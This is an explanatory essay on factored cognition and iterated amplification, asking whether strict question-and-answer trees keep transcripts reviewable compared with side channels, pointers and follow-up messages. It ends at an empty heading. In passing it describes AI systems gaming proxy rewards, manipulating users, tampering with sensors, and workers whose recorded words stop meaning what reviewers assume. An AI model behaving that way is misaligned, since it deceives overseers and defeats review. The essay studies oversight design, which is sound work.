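# Does a strict tree structure keep amplification transcripts checkable?

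## What a strict tree is and what its transcript contains

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks and giving each to a worker who knows little beyond that task. The workers can be people or AI models. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend, took up the idea because it might let people supervise work that they could neither do nor judge alone. In the simplest arrangement, the tasks form a tree, in which one worker holds the original question, gives parts of it to others, and combines their answers into a final one. In a strict tree, information passes only between the worker who asks and the worker who answers, and only as a recorded question and a recorded answer. Some writers on factored cognition favour this restriction because a reviewer can then read everything that passed between the workers.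 Others doubt that workers who cannot talk to each other can solve hard problems.

### Why anyone would review the steps

How a system reaches an answer matters little when a person or a program can judge the answer directly. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can tell whether a label fits a photograph. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, contrast such cases with tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to say whether a system is doing well. Designers could in principle train a system on eventual results, since several years of economic growth would give some evidence about a policy, but this would be very slow. Rewarding a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, may teach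 the system to keep up false appearances or manipulate the users.

The non-profit Ought also starts from the difficulty of judging answers to complex questions. Its *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) gives the example of a person choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery, who may not feel like the best judge. According to Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, a person cannot tell which of two proposed solutions to a complex task is better, and a system that learns to produce solutions that seem good is not necessarily learning to produce good ones.

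Even a reliable test of whether an output does its task can miss what else it does. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, imagines an AI system that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and see the cube solved, but this test wouldn't show whether the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Paul Christiano, replying in the same post, agrees that the problem is real and hopes to address it with a more capable overseer that has some insight into the weaker system's thinking. Reading a record of written steps is a cruder way to get that insight, and it helps only to the extent that the system actually followed those steps.

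### Amplification and HCH

Amplification means making a worker more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to assistants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough for many questions but far too little for one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person may then delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are equally able and also limited to 15 minutes, but so fast that each reply arrives at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy also gets 100 assistants, the system has 10,101 workers.

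Christiano proposed the idea as half of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a method for training AI systems. Christiano and colleagues use Amplifyᴴ(X) to denote a human expert H working with several copies of a model X. Given a question, H picks a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of such rounds, H answers the original question. X is then trained to predict the whole team's answers, the improved X assists H, and the cycle repeats. X answers at random at first, so H does all the useful work and only later becomes mainly a coordinator. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, shortens the notation to Amp(M), a human answering a question with access to a model M, and calls the loop in which M learns to imitate Amp(M) imitative amplification. Ought's project concerns the assumption behind this method, that small, mostly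 context-free steps can add up to the solution of a long problem.

If the number of workers is unlimited, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The definition is circular, but it can still give a definite answer if each Hugh answers easy questions himself and breaks the others into easier ones, because every branch then ends. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as an ideal for thinking about the finite systems that people can build.

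The name HCH has covered two different arrangements. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, calls the tree of questions and answers weak HCH. In strong HCH, people can also message each other directly and read and write a shared external memory. Zhu notes that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, whereas Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Yudkowsky reports a conversation that also suggests this, in which Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody understanding the whole. A strict tree is weak HCH limited to a finite size, and Christiano, who originated amplification, did not insist on it.

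### A multiplication as a tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the question "What is 351 × 5019?". Each worker, or node, has a workspace with three parts: the question, a body that fills with subquestions and their answers, and a space for the reply. The top worker, called the root, starts with only the question. She asks one worker for 300 × 5019, and the answer, 1,505,700, appears in the body. She asks a second worker for 50 × 5019, and 250,950 appears below it. In Ought's version, she then asks a third worker for the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 and replies with the answer. In a more regular version, the third worker calculates 1 × 5019 and the root does the addition.

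| Node | Question it receives | Answers it sees | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,505,700; 250,950; 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| First child | What is 300 × 5019? | none | 1,505,700 |
| Second child | What is 50 × 5019? | none | 250,950 |
| Third child | What is 1 × 5019? | none | 5,019 |

The root also sees the subquestions, since she wrote them. The first child sees one line of text. She can't tell from her workspace that the number 351 is involved, that two other workers exist, or what anyone will do with her answer.

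The transcript is the stored record of every question, subquestion and answer in the tree. For the work on a single question Christiano and colleagues use the form τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A): the question, each subquestion followed by its answer, and the final answer. The root's record in the regular version is therefore

(351 × 5019?, 300 × 5019?, 1,505,700, 50 × 5019?, 250,950, 1 × 5019?, 5,019, 1,761,669).

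A child that delegates nothing records only its question and its answer, and both also appear in the root's record. Without duplicates, the whole transcript contains four questions and four answers. A reviewer who has only the root's record can confirm, without multiplying anything, that 300, 50 and 1 add up to 351 and that the three products add up to 1,761,669.

The transcript omits whatever workers do in their heads. It doesn't show how the first child got from 300 × 5019 to 1,505,700, although she could have exposed part of the calculation by delegating 3 × 5019 and appending the two zeros herself. The unrecorded steps also differ between Ought's version and the regular one. Ought's root works out 1 × 5019 mentally and delegates the addition, while the regular root delegates 1 × 5019 and does the addition mentally. Splitting the work more finely makes the unrecorded steps smaller, but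 some worker always has to do the last one unaided.

Not every use of amplification produces a full tree to read. A trained copy of X answers 300 × 5019 in one step, with no nodes beneath it, because it learned in earlier rounds of training to give answers that would otherwise have needed further nodes. Christiano and colleagues stored their transcripts to train a second model to imitate H. They describe the decomposition as an artifact that training discards, and they expect the finished model to use a different procedure internally. A full transcript exists only when someone runs the full tree. It shows how the workers in that run divided the problem and combined the results, but not how a model trained on the resulting answers reaches its own.

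### The rule, and the side channels it rules out

In a strict tree, a node receives one question from its parent. It may send subquestions to its children, sees only their answers, and returns one answer to its parent. Ought sums up a worker's job in such a system in one instruction: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

Siblings, the nodes with a common parent, can still use each other's results, because the parent may copy one child's answer into another child's question. Ought's root does this when she writes 1,505,700 and 250,950 into her request for a sum. In *amplification revisited*, a chapter of Ought's programming tutorial, the worker asks subquestions one after another so that later ones can depend on earlier answers. One of the five toy tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also relies on copying. The task is to repeatedly apply a permutation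 σ, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, to an item x. To find σ²ᵏ(x), the hand-written program that stood in for the human asks for σᵏ(x), gets an item y, and then asks for σᵏ(y). Whoever answers the second question sees y but not where it came from, while the parent's record shows the copying.

Any other route by which information from one node reaches another is a side channel, whether or not anyone records it. Messages between siblings are the clearest example, as when the worker on 50 × 5019 tells the worker on 300 × 5019 that 100 × 5019 is 501,900. Shared editable notes have the same effect with a delay, since one worker can write 501,900 on a common page for another to read or overwrite. A worker with lasting memory can also carry information between branches if she answers a question in one and later takes a question elsewhere in the tree. A node might also send a message directly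 to a distant part of the tree, such as a grandparent or a cousin, bypassing the nodes in between. Ought warns that when a change can affect distant computations without flowing through the parent, it becomes less clear what a worker is supposed to do. Pointers, which are labels that stand for data or for another worker and can be passed along unopened, raise borderline cases, as do follow-up messages to a worker who has already replied.

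Keeping a tree strict in practice takes some care. In Ought's model, workers are available for about 15 minutes and then leave the pool for good, so they can't carry memories from one question to another. Within a question, a parent who waits for her children's answers can go on thinking. Ought would rather have one worker handle everything up to the first subquestion and another take over when the answer arrives, with each relying on notes in the workspace. Those notes stay inside one node, so a complete transcript has to include them. With neural networks, the architecture can let information leak between questions. Christiano and colleagues had their model answer questions in batches, but left out self-attention among the questions, which could have let the processing of one influence another, because they thought the questions should be independent.

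Workers can share some things without creating a side channel. The copies of X in those experiments all used the same context, such as a graph, but none could write to it, so it carried no information from one node to another. Ought thinks it is probably acceptable to let workers consult Google or Wikipedia where the results change slowly compared with the work. A computer that keeps its state between workers' sessions is a side channel, because what one worker does on it changes what the next one finds.

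### A tree of 121 nodes

The multiplication example has too few nodes to show what the restriction means at scale. Suppose every node has three children, down to the fourth level below the root, where workers answer directly. The rows then hold 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 nodes, for a total of 121, of which 40 delegate. Christiano and colleagues give an example that could fill the upper rows, a comparison of two public transit designs. The root question is which design is better, and the root's children compare usefulness, compare costs and search for risks. The usefulness node delegates questions about the needs each design serves, capacity and general performance. The performance node delegates questions about delays, speeds and waiting times, and the cost of the last mile of a journey.

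The transcript of such a tree holds 121 questions and 121 answers, plus any notes. A subtree is a node and everything delegated below it. It contains 40 nodes if it starts at a child of the root, and 13, 4, or 1 if it starts one, two, or three levels further down. The 121 nodes form 7,260 possible pairs, and a strict tree lets 120 of them communicate directly. Two workers in the bottom row, under different children of the root, are eight links apart. For a finding to get from one to the other, four nodes in succession have to include it in their answers, and then the root and three nodes below it have to include it in their questions. The transcript contains all eight of those texts. A direct message would need only one text, and the seven nodes in between would not see it.

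## The case for forbidding side channels

No single source makes the whole argument for a strict tree. Ought explains why workers should pass information through their parents and why each should see only a little at a time. Christiano adds a security reason for limiting what they see. A complete ban on side channels goes further than either, because Ought also describes arrangements with follow-up messages and Christiano did not insist on a strict tree. The strongest version of the argument follows.

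1. Completeness: in a strict tree, a node's record contains everything that other nodes contributed to its answer. Ought supplies the working conditions that would make this true. The conclusion about the record is a reconstruction.
2. Bounded reading: a reviewer has time for each local check, in which she judges one node's answer from its question and its children's answers alone. Ought proposes a size limit on what workers see. Its extension to reviewers is a reconstruction.
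3. Composition: if every leaf (a node without children) is right, and every parent is right given its children's answers, then the root is right. The proof is a reconstruction by a standard method, although Christiano reasons in a similar way about attacks on workers.
4. The ban: side channels can undermine completeness, bounded reading and composition, so designers should forbid them. This step is also a reconstruction.

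### Completeness

With Ought's isolated workspaces and 15-minute limit, a worker sees other nodes' work only through her parent's question and her children's answers, both of which are on her record. The rest of her answer comes from her own knowledge and reasoning, or from shared reference material.

A single record shows these contributions but not their full history. For example, a worker in the bottom row of the 121-node tree receives only her question from other nodes. If the question contains a wrong figure, the reviewer can check the parent's record to see whether the figure was in the parent's own question or in another child's answer. If it was in neither, the parent introduced it. The reviewer can repeat this check one level at a time, which is why completeness also matters for tracing a mistake to one branch.

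Even a true and helpful message between workers can make an answer hard to check. Suppose two transit designs are being compared, and the worker on costs tells the worker on waiting times that one design will probably lose half its buses. The second worker then estimates long waits for that design. A reviewer who reads only the second worker's question and answer finds no reason for the long waits, and may reject a well-founded estimate or accept it for a reason the reviewer made up. A log of the message would solve this particular problem.

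### Bounded reading

The record of a node with b children contains 2b + 2 texts: the question, b subquestions, b answers and the final answer. In the 121-node tree, each of the 40 nodes that delegate has eight texts, and each of the 81 leaves has two. With a limit of 100 words per text, the longest local check covers 800 words. Checking the whole tree means reading 482 texts, because almost every text appears in both a parent's record and a child's. But several reviewers can share the work, and another level of nodes adds checks without making any of them longer.

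Ought wants to limit the visible part of a workspace to a fixed, finite size, whether the workspace is plain text, an outline or a computer desktop. Its stated reason is that if a worker can only ever see finitely many things, her policy (the rule that maps what she sees to what she does) is finite too. The same limit caps how much a reviewer has to read, but not how long she has to think, since a ten-word answer may depend on expertise she lacks. A short record may also contain a pointer to a whole book, and a reviewer who doesn't open it checks only how the workers used the book, not what it says.

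Unrestricted messages would remove the cap on how much each worker reads, since any of the other 120 nodes could message it many times. Designers could restore the cap by allowing each worker, say, two incoming messages of 100 words. The need to cap reading therefore supports limiting messages, but doesn't require banning them.

### Composition

Call an answer right if it correctly answers the question that its node received. Suppose that two conditions hold:

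- (L) Every leaf's answer is right.
- (P) For every parent, if all its children's answers are right, then its own answer is right.

The height of a node is the number of links between it and the furthest leaf below it, so a leaf has height 0 and the root of the 121-node tree has height 4. The proof is by induction on height. Answers at height 0 are right by L. For any height h above 0, if the answers at all smaller heights are right, then the children of a node at height h have right answers, and by P so does the node itself. Repeating this step for each height in turn shows that the root's answer is right.

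Reviewers check the 121-node tree one node at a time, starting with the 81 nodes in the bottom row and moving up through rows of 27, 9, 3 and 1. No reviewer has to understand the whole transit comparison. The person who checks the root only needs to know whether the verdict follows from the child nodes' answers about usefulness, costs and risks.

L and P are demanding because they require answers to be right, not just to look right to a reviewer. Ought points out that the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of workers. If each of 121 workers independently had a 1% chance of making a new mistake, the tree would be free of mistakes only about 30% of the time, though some mistakes would not affect the root. Ought also worries about failures that no worker can see from her own workspace, so steps that all look sound may still produce a bad answer.

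### Where a lateral message breaks the proof

The induction works because the proof covers children before parents, so when it reaches a node, it has already covered everything the node relies on. Messages between siblings can destroy this order. Suppose two of the root's children can talk in the earlier example, 351 × 5019. The worker on 300 × 5019 misreads the second number as 5018, gets 1,505,400 and sends this to the worker on 50 × 5019. To save time, the second worker divides it by six, gets 250,900 and sends that back. The first worker multiplies it by six and takes the result as confirmation. Each of these wrong answers follows from the other. The root adds them to 5,019 and returns 1,761,319, which is 350 too low.

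A reviewer who can multiply will catch both errors, whatever the two workers said to each other. The proof requires each answer to be right given the children's answers, wherever the worker got the idea. But if the reviewer cannot establish an answer from the question and the children's answers, and accepts it because of a message, she has checked only a weaker condition, that the answer is right if the children's answers and the message are right.

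To use the weaker condition, the proof also has to show that the message is right. But the sender may be at the same height as the recipient or higher, and the induction has not yet covered nodes there. When two workers rely on each other's messages, as in the example, the argument becomes circular. If the messages are not recorded, the reviewer doesn't know there is an extra condition to check. If they are recorded and never form a loop, the reviewer can repair the proof by checking each sender before the worker who relies on the message. In a strict tree, the reviewer has a suitable order from the start and doesn't need to look for loops.

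Information that passes through the parent doesn't cause this problem. The root could have asked, "If 300 × 5019 is 1,505,400, what is 50 × 5019?" The child's answer, 250,900, would be right for that question. The false figure would appear in the root's own record as a premise she chose to rely on, and her local check would have to cover it.

### What a worker is supposed to do

Ought's own reason for routing information through the parent concerns the worker's instructions. Programmers call a data structure functional if editing it produces a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. Ought treats both data and workers this way. Someone who messages a worker through the pointer @1 gets back a reply and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the worker after the exchange. @1 still stands for the worker before the exchange, so anyone else who holds @1 notices no difference.

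With structures like these, a worker can affect the rest of the tree only through what she returns, and her job is to return what helps her parent most. Shared data that anyone can alter would make the job less clear. Suppose that a parent in the transit tree asks for the worst case, and the child enters a very low bus speed in a table that the whole tree uses. A worker on costs mistakes the entry for the expected speed and concludes that the city must buy far more buses. To avoid misleading other workers, the child would have to know who reads the table and why, which she can't find out with one workspace and 15 minutes. A reviewer has a similar problem, because the edit answers the parent's question well but is still a mistake for the tree as a whole.

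Among Ought's reasons, this one comes closest to an argument against side channels, although it concerns how to describe the job, not how to review the work. It also allows for some changes. A system that talks with a user must handle a world that changes at every message, so Ought suggests a special pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who gives the pointer to a child loses access to it, and it expires after one message, when the reply brings a new one. Only one worker at a time can then act on the outside world, and that ability moves between workers along with the questions.

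### Counting the links

A tree of n nodes has n − 1 parent-child links but n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of nodes. The 121-node tree has 120 links and 7,260 possible pairs, or about 60 pairs per link. Adding another level, with three children for each leaf, would give 364 nodes, 363 links and 66,066 possible pairs, or 182 pairs per link. As the tree gains nodes, the number of links grows linearly and the number of possible pairs grows roughly quadratically.

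The larger number is an upper limit on how many pairs of workers could exchange messages. Most pairs would have nothing to discuss, and workers with 15 minutes each have little time for messages. If every worker sent one lateral message, the transcript would gain 121 texts on top of its 242 questions and answers. A reviewer could handle that many if she had a log of the messages.

Forbidding side channels gives a reviewer a short list of places to look for the source of a strange answer before she has read anything. In a strict tree, a leaf's answer can directly involve only one other node, its parent, and a delegating node's answer can directly involve at most four. If nodes can also send unrecorded messages, the influence could have come from any of 120 nodes. Even if few of them sent messages, the reviewer has to consider them all because she can't tell which were silent.

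### Supervising process

Completeness and bounded reading are of little use if the words on the record don't mean what a reader takes them to mean. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought address how training can cause this mismatch. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly. At the other end are outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result.

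People already trust many results because of the process behind them. Before the James Webb Space Telescope had operated in space, engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe how a person might find out whether iron supplements would help. The person makes the question precise, searches for studies, and checks that each one had subjects similar to them, was a randomised trial or an analysis of such trials, and had an acceptable risk of bias. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. Each step makes sense by itself, so a supervisor can judge it without knowing whether iron will help.

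Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process-based systems for much the same reasons as Christiano and colleagues. Results can take decades to arrive, and a system trained on a stand-in for them may learn to game it. A sufficiently capable system might even raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. They think people may be able to avoid this if they understand every component's role and have good arguments that the component fills it.

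Their warning about end-to-end optimisation, which means adjusting every component at once to improve one overall score, bears most directly on transcripts. They concede that this almost always improves a system by the chosen measure, but say it "messes with the meaning of the components", and people soon cannot interpret any of them in isolation. Labels can also mislead, as in MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi. Its "dynamics network" maps a state and an action to a future state, so it looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts this network together with two others to maximise reward, so its states need not correspond to anything a person could interpret.

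The same thing could happen inside a strict tree. Suppose developers trained all the workers in the transit comparison together on how highly users rated the final verdict. The worker on delays might learn to write "moderate" whenever users would like a design for other reasons, because that word makes the root more likely to give a popular verdict. Every text would still pass between a parent and a child and be on the record, but a reviewer who took "moderate" as a statement about delays would be wrong. The ban on side channels therefore needs a companion rule that training should reward each worker for answering the question it received. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument supports this companion rule, but they do not argue that workers should never exchange messages.

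Developers might not keep to a ban on side channels. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to optimise for overall scores, and they acknowledge that end-to-end training replaced the more structured systems used in early vision and language research. They suggest that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by rejecting any change that blurred a component's role. In the comments on the post, one reader asks why maintainers would build in that rule when they could get better results without it. The reader thinks modular systems are more likely to win on cost, because builders can train one general vision network and use it in many different robots. Another reader replies that optimising for results alone might produce a system that misbehaves in unfamiliar conditions, which its maintainers would probably want to avoid. But if cost is the deciding factor, developers will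 keep the components separate only while doing so saves them money.

### Keeping inputs small

The arguments so far assume that workers are trying to help and sometimes make mistakes. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano also considers attacks, which he defines as sequences of messages that make an agent stop behaving cooperatively. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, mentions misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as possible examples. Adding more copies of the same worker gives no protection, since an argument that convinces one copy will convince the others. A corrupted worker may also try to pass the attack on to other workers.

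Christiano's remedy is to break questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He provisionally measures the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who picks queries at random, using a wide mixture of methods, would pick Q. Elaborate and unusual queries have low probability and therefore high complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and k⁰ the complexity at which workers can't break queries down any further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, a group can split a dangerous query until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on a single worker, and a group made up of such groups should be harder still to attack. As in the composition proof, the safety of the whole rests on the safety of small pieces. Christiano says that the group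 must also be cooperative whenever all its members are, and he regards this as an open question.

Splitting a query makes it simpler if the subquery could have come from many different queries. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that, with 16 subqueries per query, each has to lose about five bits of information about the original, so that nobody could reliably guess the original from it. A colleague's message about the purpose of the whole project would restore some of that information, which is another reason to keep workers apart.

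Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contains no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He bases the lower number on what people could test. One person writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He expects a deliberate search to find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, which would make 100 million feasible to test. These are intuitions about a test he proposes, and he reports no results from it. Saunders illustrates how small such inputs are by equating the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ with phrases of two to seven words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or with 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image.

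Saunders calls this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. Workers may read only inputs from a finite set, although they can pass larger pieces of data to each other without opening them. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person reads as much as they can in anywhere from 15 minutes to a day. Saunders thinks corruption could spread easily among high-bandwidth workers.

Side channels would quickly use up a worker's small reading allowance. If a worker sees a question and three answers, and each could be any of 100 texts, there are 100⁴, or 10⁸, possible combinations. One lateral message from the same stock of 100 texts raises the number to 10¹⁰, and a paragraph of free text would allow far too many combinations to test exhaustively. A long question from the parent would cause the same problem. The security argument supports a limit on the total a worker reads, whoever sends it. It counts against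 a short lateral message only because the message takes up room that a question or an answer could have used.

The limit would make the system much worse at some tasks. People can translate a French sentence without being able to break that skill into steps, and Christiano accepts that translation would get worse if no worker saw a whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might have no knowledge of French and only suggest using a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to use outside information well, including human expertise.

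Christiano also gives some evidence that tiny inputs can support a judgement about something large. Saunders quotes his account of a game where two debaters argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. But the game was informal, and it relied on debaters who could see the whole image and choose which claims to make.

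Saunders points out that a lookup table, which lists a response to every possible input, could replace a worker with a finite set of inputs. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could solve a problem should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could solve it. Designers would also have to work out in advance explicit steps for handling hard philosophical questions, whereas a person with a good summary might reach a sensible decision without having worked out such steps. Thinking this through made Saunders more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

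## The case for allowing side channels that are recorded

Recording side channels would solve several of the problems they cause. A reviewer could read the message that made a worker expect long waits and judge the estimate. She could also see who wrote first and check the sender before the recipient. On this view, side channels need not be banned as long as the record is complete, whatever structure the communication has.

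A record is complete if, for everything a worker wrote, it stores all that the worker had seen by then and where each piece came from. Current research on groups of cooperating AI agents uses records much like this without requiring a tree. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for locating the causes of failures in such groups, defines the record of step t as

oₜ = (xₜ, yₜ, a(t), step_idₜ, agent_idₜ),

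where a(t) is the component that acts, xₜ is its input, yₜ is its output, and the last two entries identify the step and the agent. Any pattern of messages fits this format if one component acts at a time. But an input doesn't always reveal its own origin. According to *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), it is hard to find the responsible agent when logs record surface interactions and leave out how information flowed between them. A log of the transit comparison might show that a worker read "half the buses will be lost". The reviewer also needs to know who wrote those words and what that person had read.

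Ought's taxonomy of amplification methods adds features to the question-and-answer tree one at a time, and each loosens the tree's structure further. Ought's aim is to let workers solve harder problems, so this section infers the demands on a reviewer from how the features work, not from Ought's claims about review.

### Pointers to data

In the multiplication example, each worker reads every word of her question. Ought points out that this rules out even simple tasks with large inputs, such as sorting a list of a million elements, because the list wouldn't fit into the first worker's question. Pointers avoid this problem. The first worker receives "Sort #1" and can either open #1 to see what it stands for or pass it on unopened.

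Ought doesn't specify how to do the sort, but merge sort works. The root asks one worker to split #1 and gets back #2 and #3, which each stand for half the list. The root then asks two more workers to sort the halves, receives #4 and #5, and asks another worker to merge them. The merging worker opens only the first element of each list, puts the smaller one first and delegates the rest. The workers who sort the halves do the same as the root, and after 20 rounds of halving every list has at most one element. No worker sees more than a few elements, and the root sees none.

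The transcript now has to store what each pointer stands for and which pointers each worker opened. Checking each step locally is still enough, because workers pass pointers only inside questions and answers, and the data the pointers refer to never change. The root's reviewer can reason, without knowing what the list contains, that the result is right if #4 and #5 are the sorted halves and the merge is right.

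However, a parent can pass on a pointer to a long text without reading the text. The worker on costs might return such a pointer, and the parent might hand it unopened to the worker on waiting times. The parent's reviewer has no reason to open it either, so whoever reviews the worker on costs has to open everything in that worker's answer.

Ought also notes that delegation and pointers together are enough for any computation. The workers could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each worker would carry out one step and see only the current position on the tape. In principle, a large enough tree can therefore compute anything that workers who exchange messages can. The argument for messages must then be that they save work or make the work easier to divide.

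### Follow-up messages

A worker in a strict tree answers once and can't be asked a follow-up question. Ought's next extension separates creating a worker from asking her something. A parent creates a worker and receives the pointer @1, which stands for a worker who has seen nothing. The parent asks @1, "How long will riders wait under the first design?" and gets the answer "5 minutes" along with @2, which stands for the same worker after this exchange. The parent can then ask @2, "And if a third of the buses break down?" and get "7.5 minutes" along with @3.

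The second question makes no sense by itself, but @2 knows what it refers to. Messages can also go the other way, as when a child asks her parent which unit to use. (A node that could inspect the rest of the tree might find this out for itself.)

The numbering keeps the worker's history readable, because each state is the one before it plus one exchange:

- @2 = @1 + (first question, "5 minutes")
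- @3 = @2 + (second question, "7.5 minutes")

To see what led to the answer "7.5 minutes", a reviewer starts at @3 and reads back to @1. If the parent returns to @1 and asks something else, this creates a new state, @4, whose history contains neither of the earlier exchanges. If the log only listed three answers from "the worker on waiting times", the reviewer would have to guess which earlier answers the worker remembered each time.

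Named states also remove the circularity that lateral messages brought into the composition proof. A message can go only to a state that already exists, so the exchanges have an order. In the earlier example, where two workers misled each other about 351 × 5019, naming each worker's states separately turns the loop into a sequence. The first worker claims that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,400, the second derives 250,900 from that claim, and the first then repeats 1,505,400 with more confidence. The reviewer starts with the earliest claim, which depends on no message, and finds that the correct product is 1,505,700. The induction can run over exchanges in order of time instead of over nodes in order of height, provided that reviewers check every message as well as every final answer.

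Each check gets longer, though, because the reviewer has to judge a reply against everything the worker had seen by then. If a worker consults three new children for each reply, the check on her first reply covers 8 texts and the check on her fourth covers 32.

People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so the same person couldn't resume from @1 twice. Ought would again have different people take over from the notes in the workspace. This loses any thoughts the earlier person didn't write down, but it helps the reviewer, because anything passed from @2 to @3 has to be in writing. An AI model could resume from an exact copy of its earlier state, which might contain more than the written history does.

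### Pointers to workers, and strong HCH

A message can also contain a pointer to a worker. If a parent includes @2 in a question to another child, that child can consult @2 without going through the parent. Ought traces this kind of internal dialogue to strong HCH, where a worker remains available to anyone who holds a pointer to her instead of disappearing after one answer, as in weak HCH.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* illustrates what the shared memory in strong HCH might add with the example of someone who knows no calculus working out how to build a rocket. Zhu, who wrote the FAQ, expects weak HCH to struggle because the task requires workers to accumulate a lot of knowledge. In strong HCH, the shared memory could hold that knowledge while individual workers contribute to it like ants in a colony. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details.

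Direct messages and shared memory need different records. A message to @2 produces a new state, say @5, and its content can influence other workers only if someone passes on the reply or @5. The transcript has to store which state received each message, which state resulted, and how the sender got the pointer. An entry in shared memory can influence anyone who later reads that page, so the transcript has to store every version of each page and every time it was read.

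A local check is no longer enough under either arrangement, because an answer may depend on work that isn't in the question or in any child's answer.

### One answer and three histories

In the 121-node transit tree, a worker in the bottom row of the costs subtree receives the question "How many buses must the city buy to run line 4 at rush hour?" along with pointers to the workers on waiting times, speeds and delays, who are all in the usefulness subtree. She sends each of them one message.

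| Worker consulted | Message | Reply | What the worker's earlier history shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting times | How often do buses run? | Every 10 minutes | The parent had asked about rush hour |
| Speeds | How long is a round trip on line 4? | 80 minutes | The parent had asked about evenings |
| Delays | What share of buses is out of service? | One in five | The parent had asked about the whole day |

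An 80-minute round trip with a bus every 10 minutes takes 8 buses. If one in five is out of service, the city needs 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 buses, and the worker answers "10".

A reviewer doing a local check sees only the question and the number 10. With a log of the messages, she can follow the arithmetic and will probably approve it. She finds the mistake only when she reads the earlier history of the worker assigned to speeds, which shows that the 80-minute figure is for evening trips. If a rush-hour trip takes 110 minutes, line 4 needs 11 buses on the road and the city has to buy 14. The other two histories contain nothing that changes the answer, but the reviewer couldn't know this without reading them.

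Each of the three workers had earlier answered a question from her parent with the help of three children, so her history already contained 8 texts. The message and reply bring it to 10. The reviewer therefore reads 32 texts, including the original question and answer, instead of the two she would read in a strict tree. If the three workers had each consulted three others with similar histories, the reviewer would have to read 122 texts. One more round of consultation would raise that to 392, which is more than the 242 texts in the strict tree's whole transcript.

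Stricter rules for messages could shorten the check. If every message had to make sense by itself, the worker would have asked, "How long is a round trip on line 4 at rush hour?" The reply could be judged against that question alone. The asking worker's reviewer could rely on the reply as she would on a child's answer, and the reviewer of the worker on speeds would check it. But a self-contained question could also go to a new child, as a strict tree allows, although the child might have to repeat some work. A lasting worker is useful because she remembers her earlier work, but a reviewer has to read whatever part of that work the reply relies on.

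### A human with nothing left to manage

One objection to strong HCH is that an assistant that remembers earlier exchanges could do the whole job alone. After enough rounds of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, the copies of the model that assist the human may be more capable than the human. If each copy answers only once, the human has to split a hard problem into parts that fit into single replies. But if copies remember earlier exchanges, the human can give the original question to one copy and keep telling it to continue, without dividing the problem at all. The next model is then trained on the answers of a single model that had plenty of time to think. That might be safe, but the reasons for trusting factored cognition no longer apply.

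The record could still contain every instruction to continue and every reply, but the replies would form one long train of thought, each dependent on all the earlier ones, so separate reviewers would have no small steps to check. Ought gives each workspace a budget, a maximum number of calls to workers that a parent can divide among its children. This would limit the length of the conversation but wouldn't prevent it, since the human could use the entire budget on one worker.

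An instruction not to work this way would be hard for the human to follow, because useful follow-ups gradually turn into handing over the task, and each step may improve the answer while making it harder to check. A limit of, say, two follow-ups per worker would be arbitrary, but software could enforce it.

### Edits and lasting workspaces

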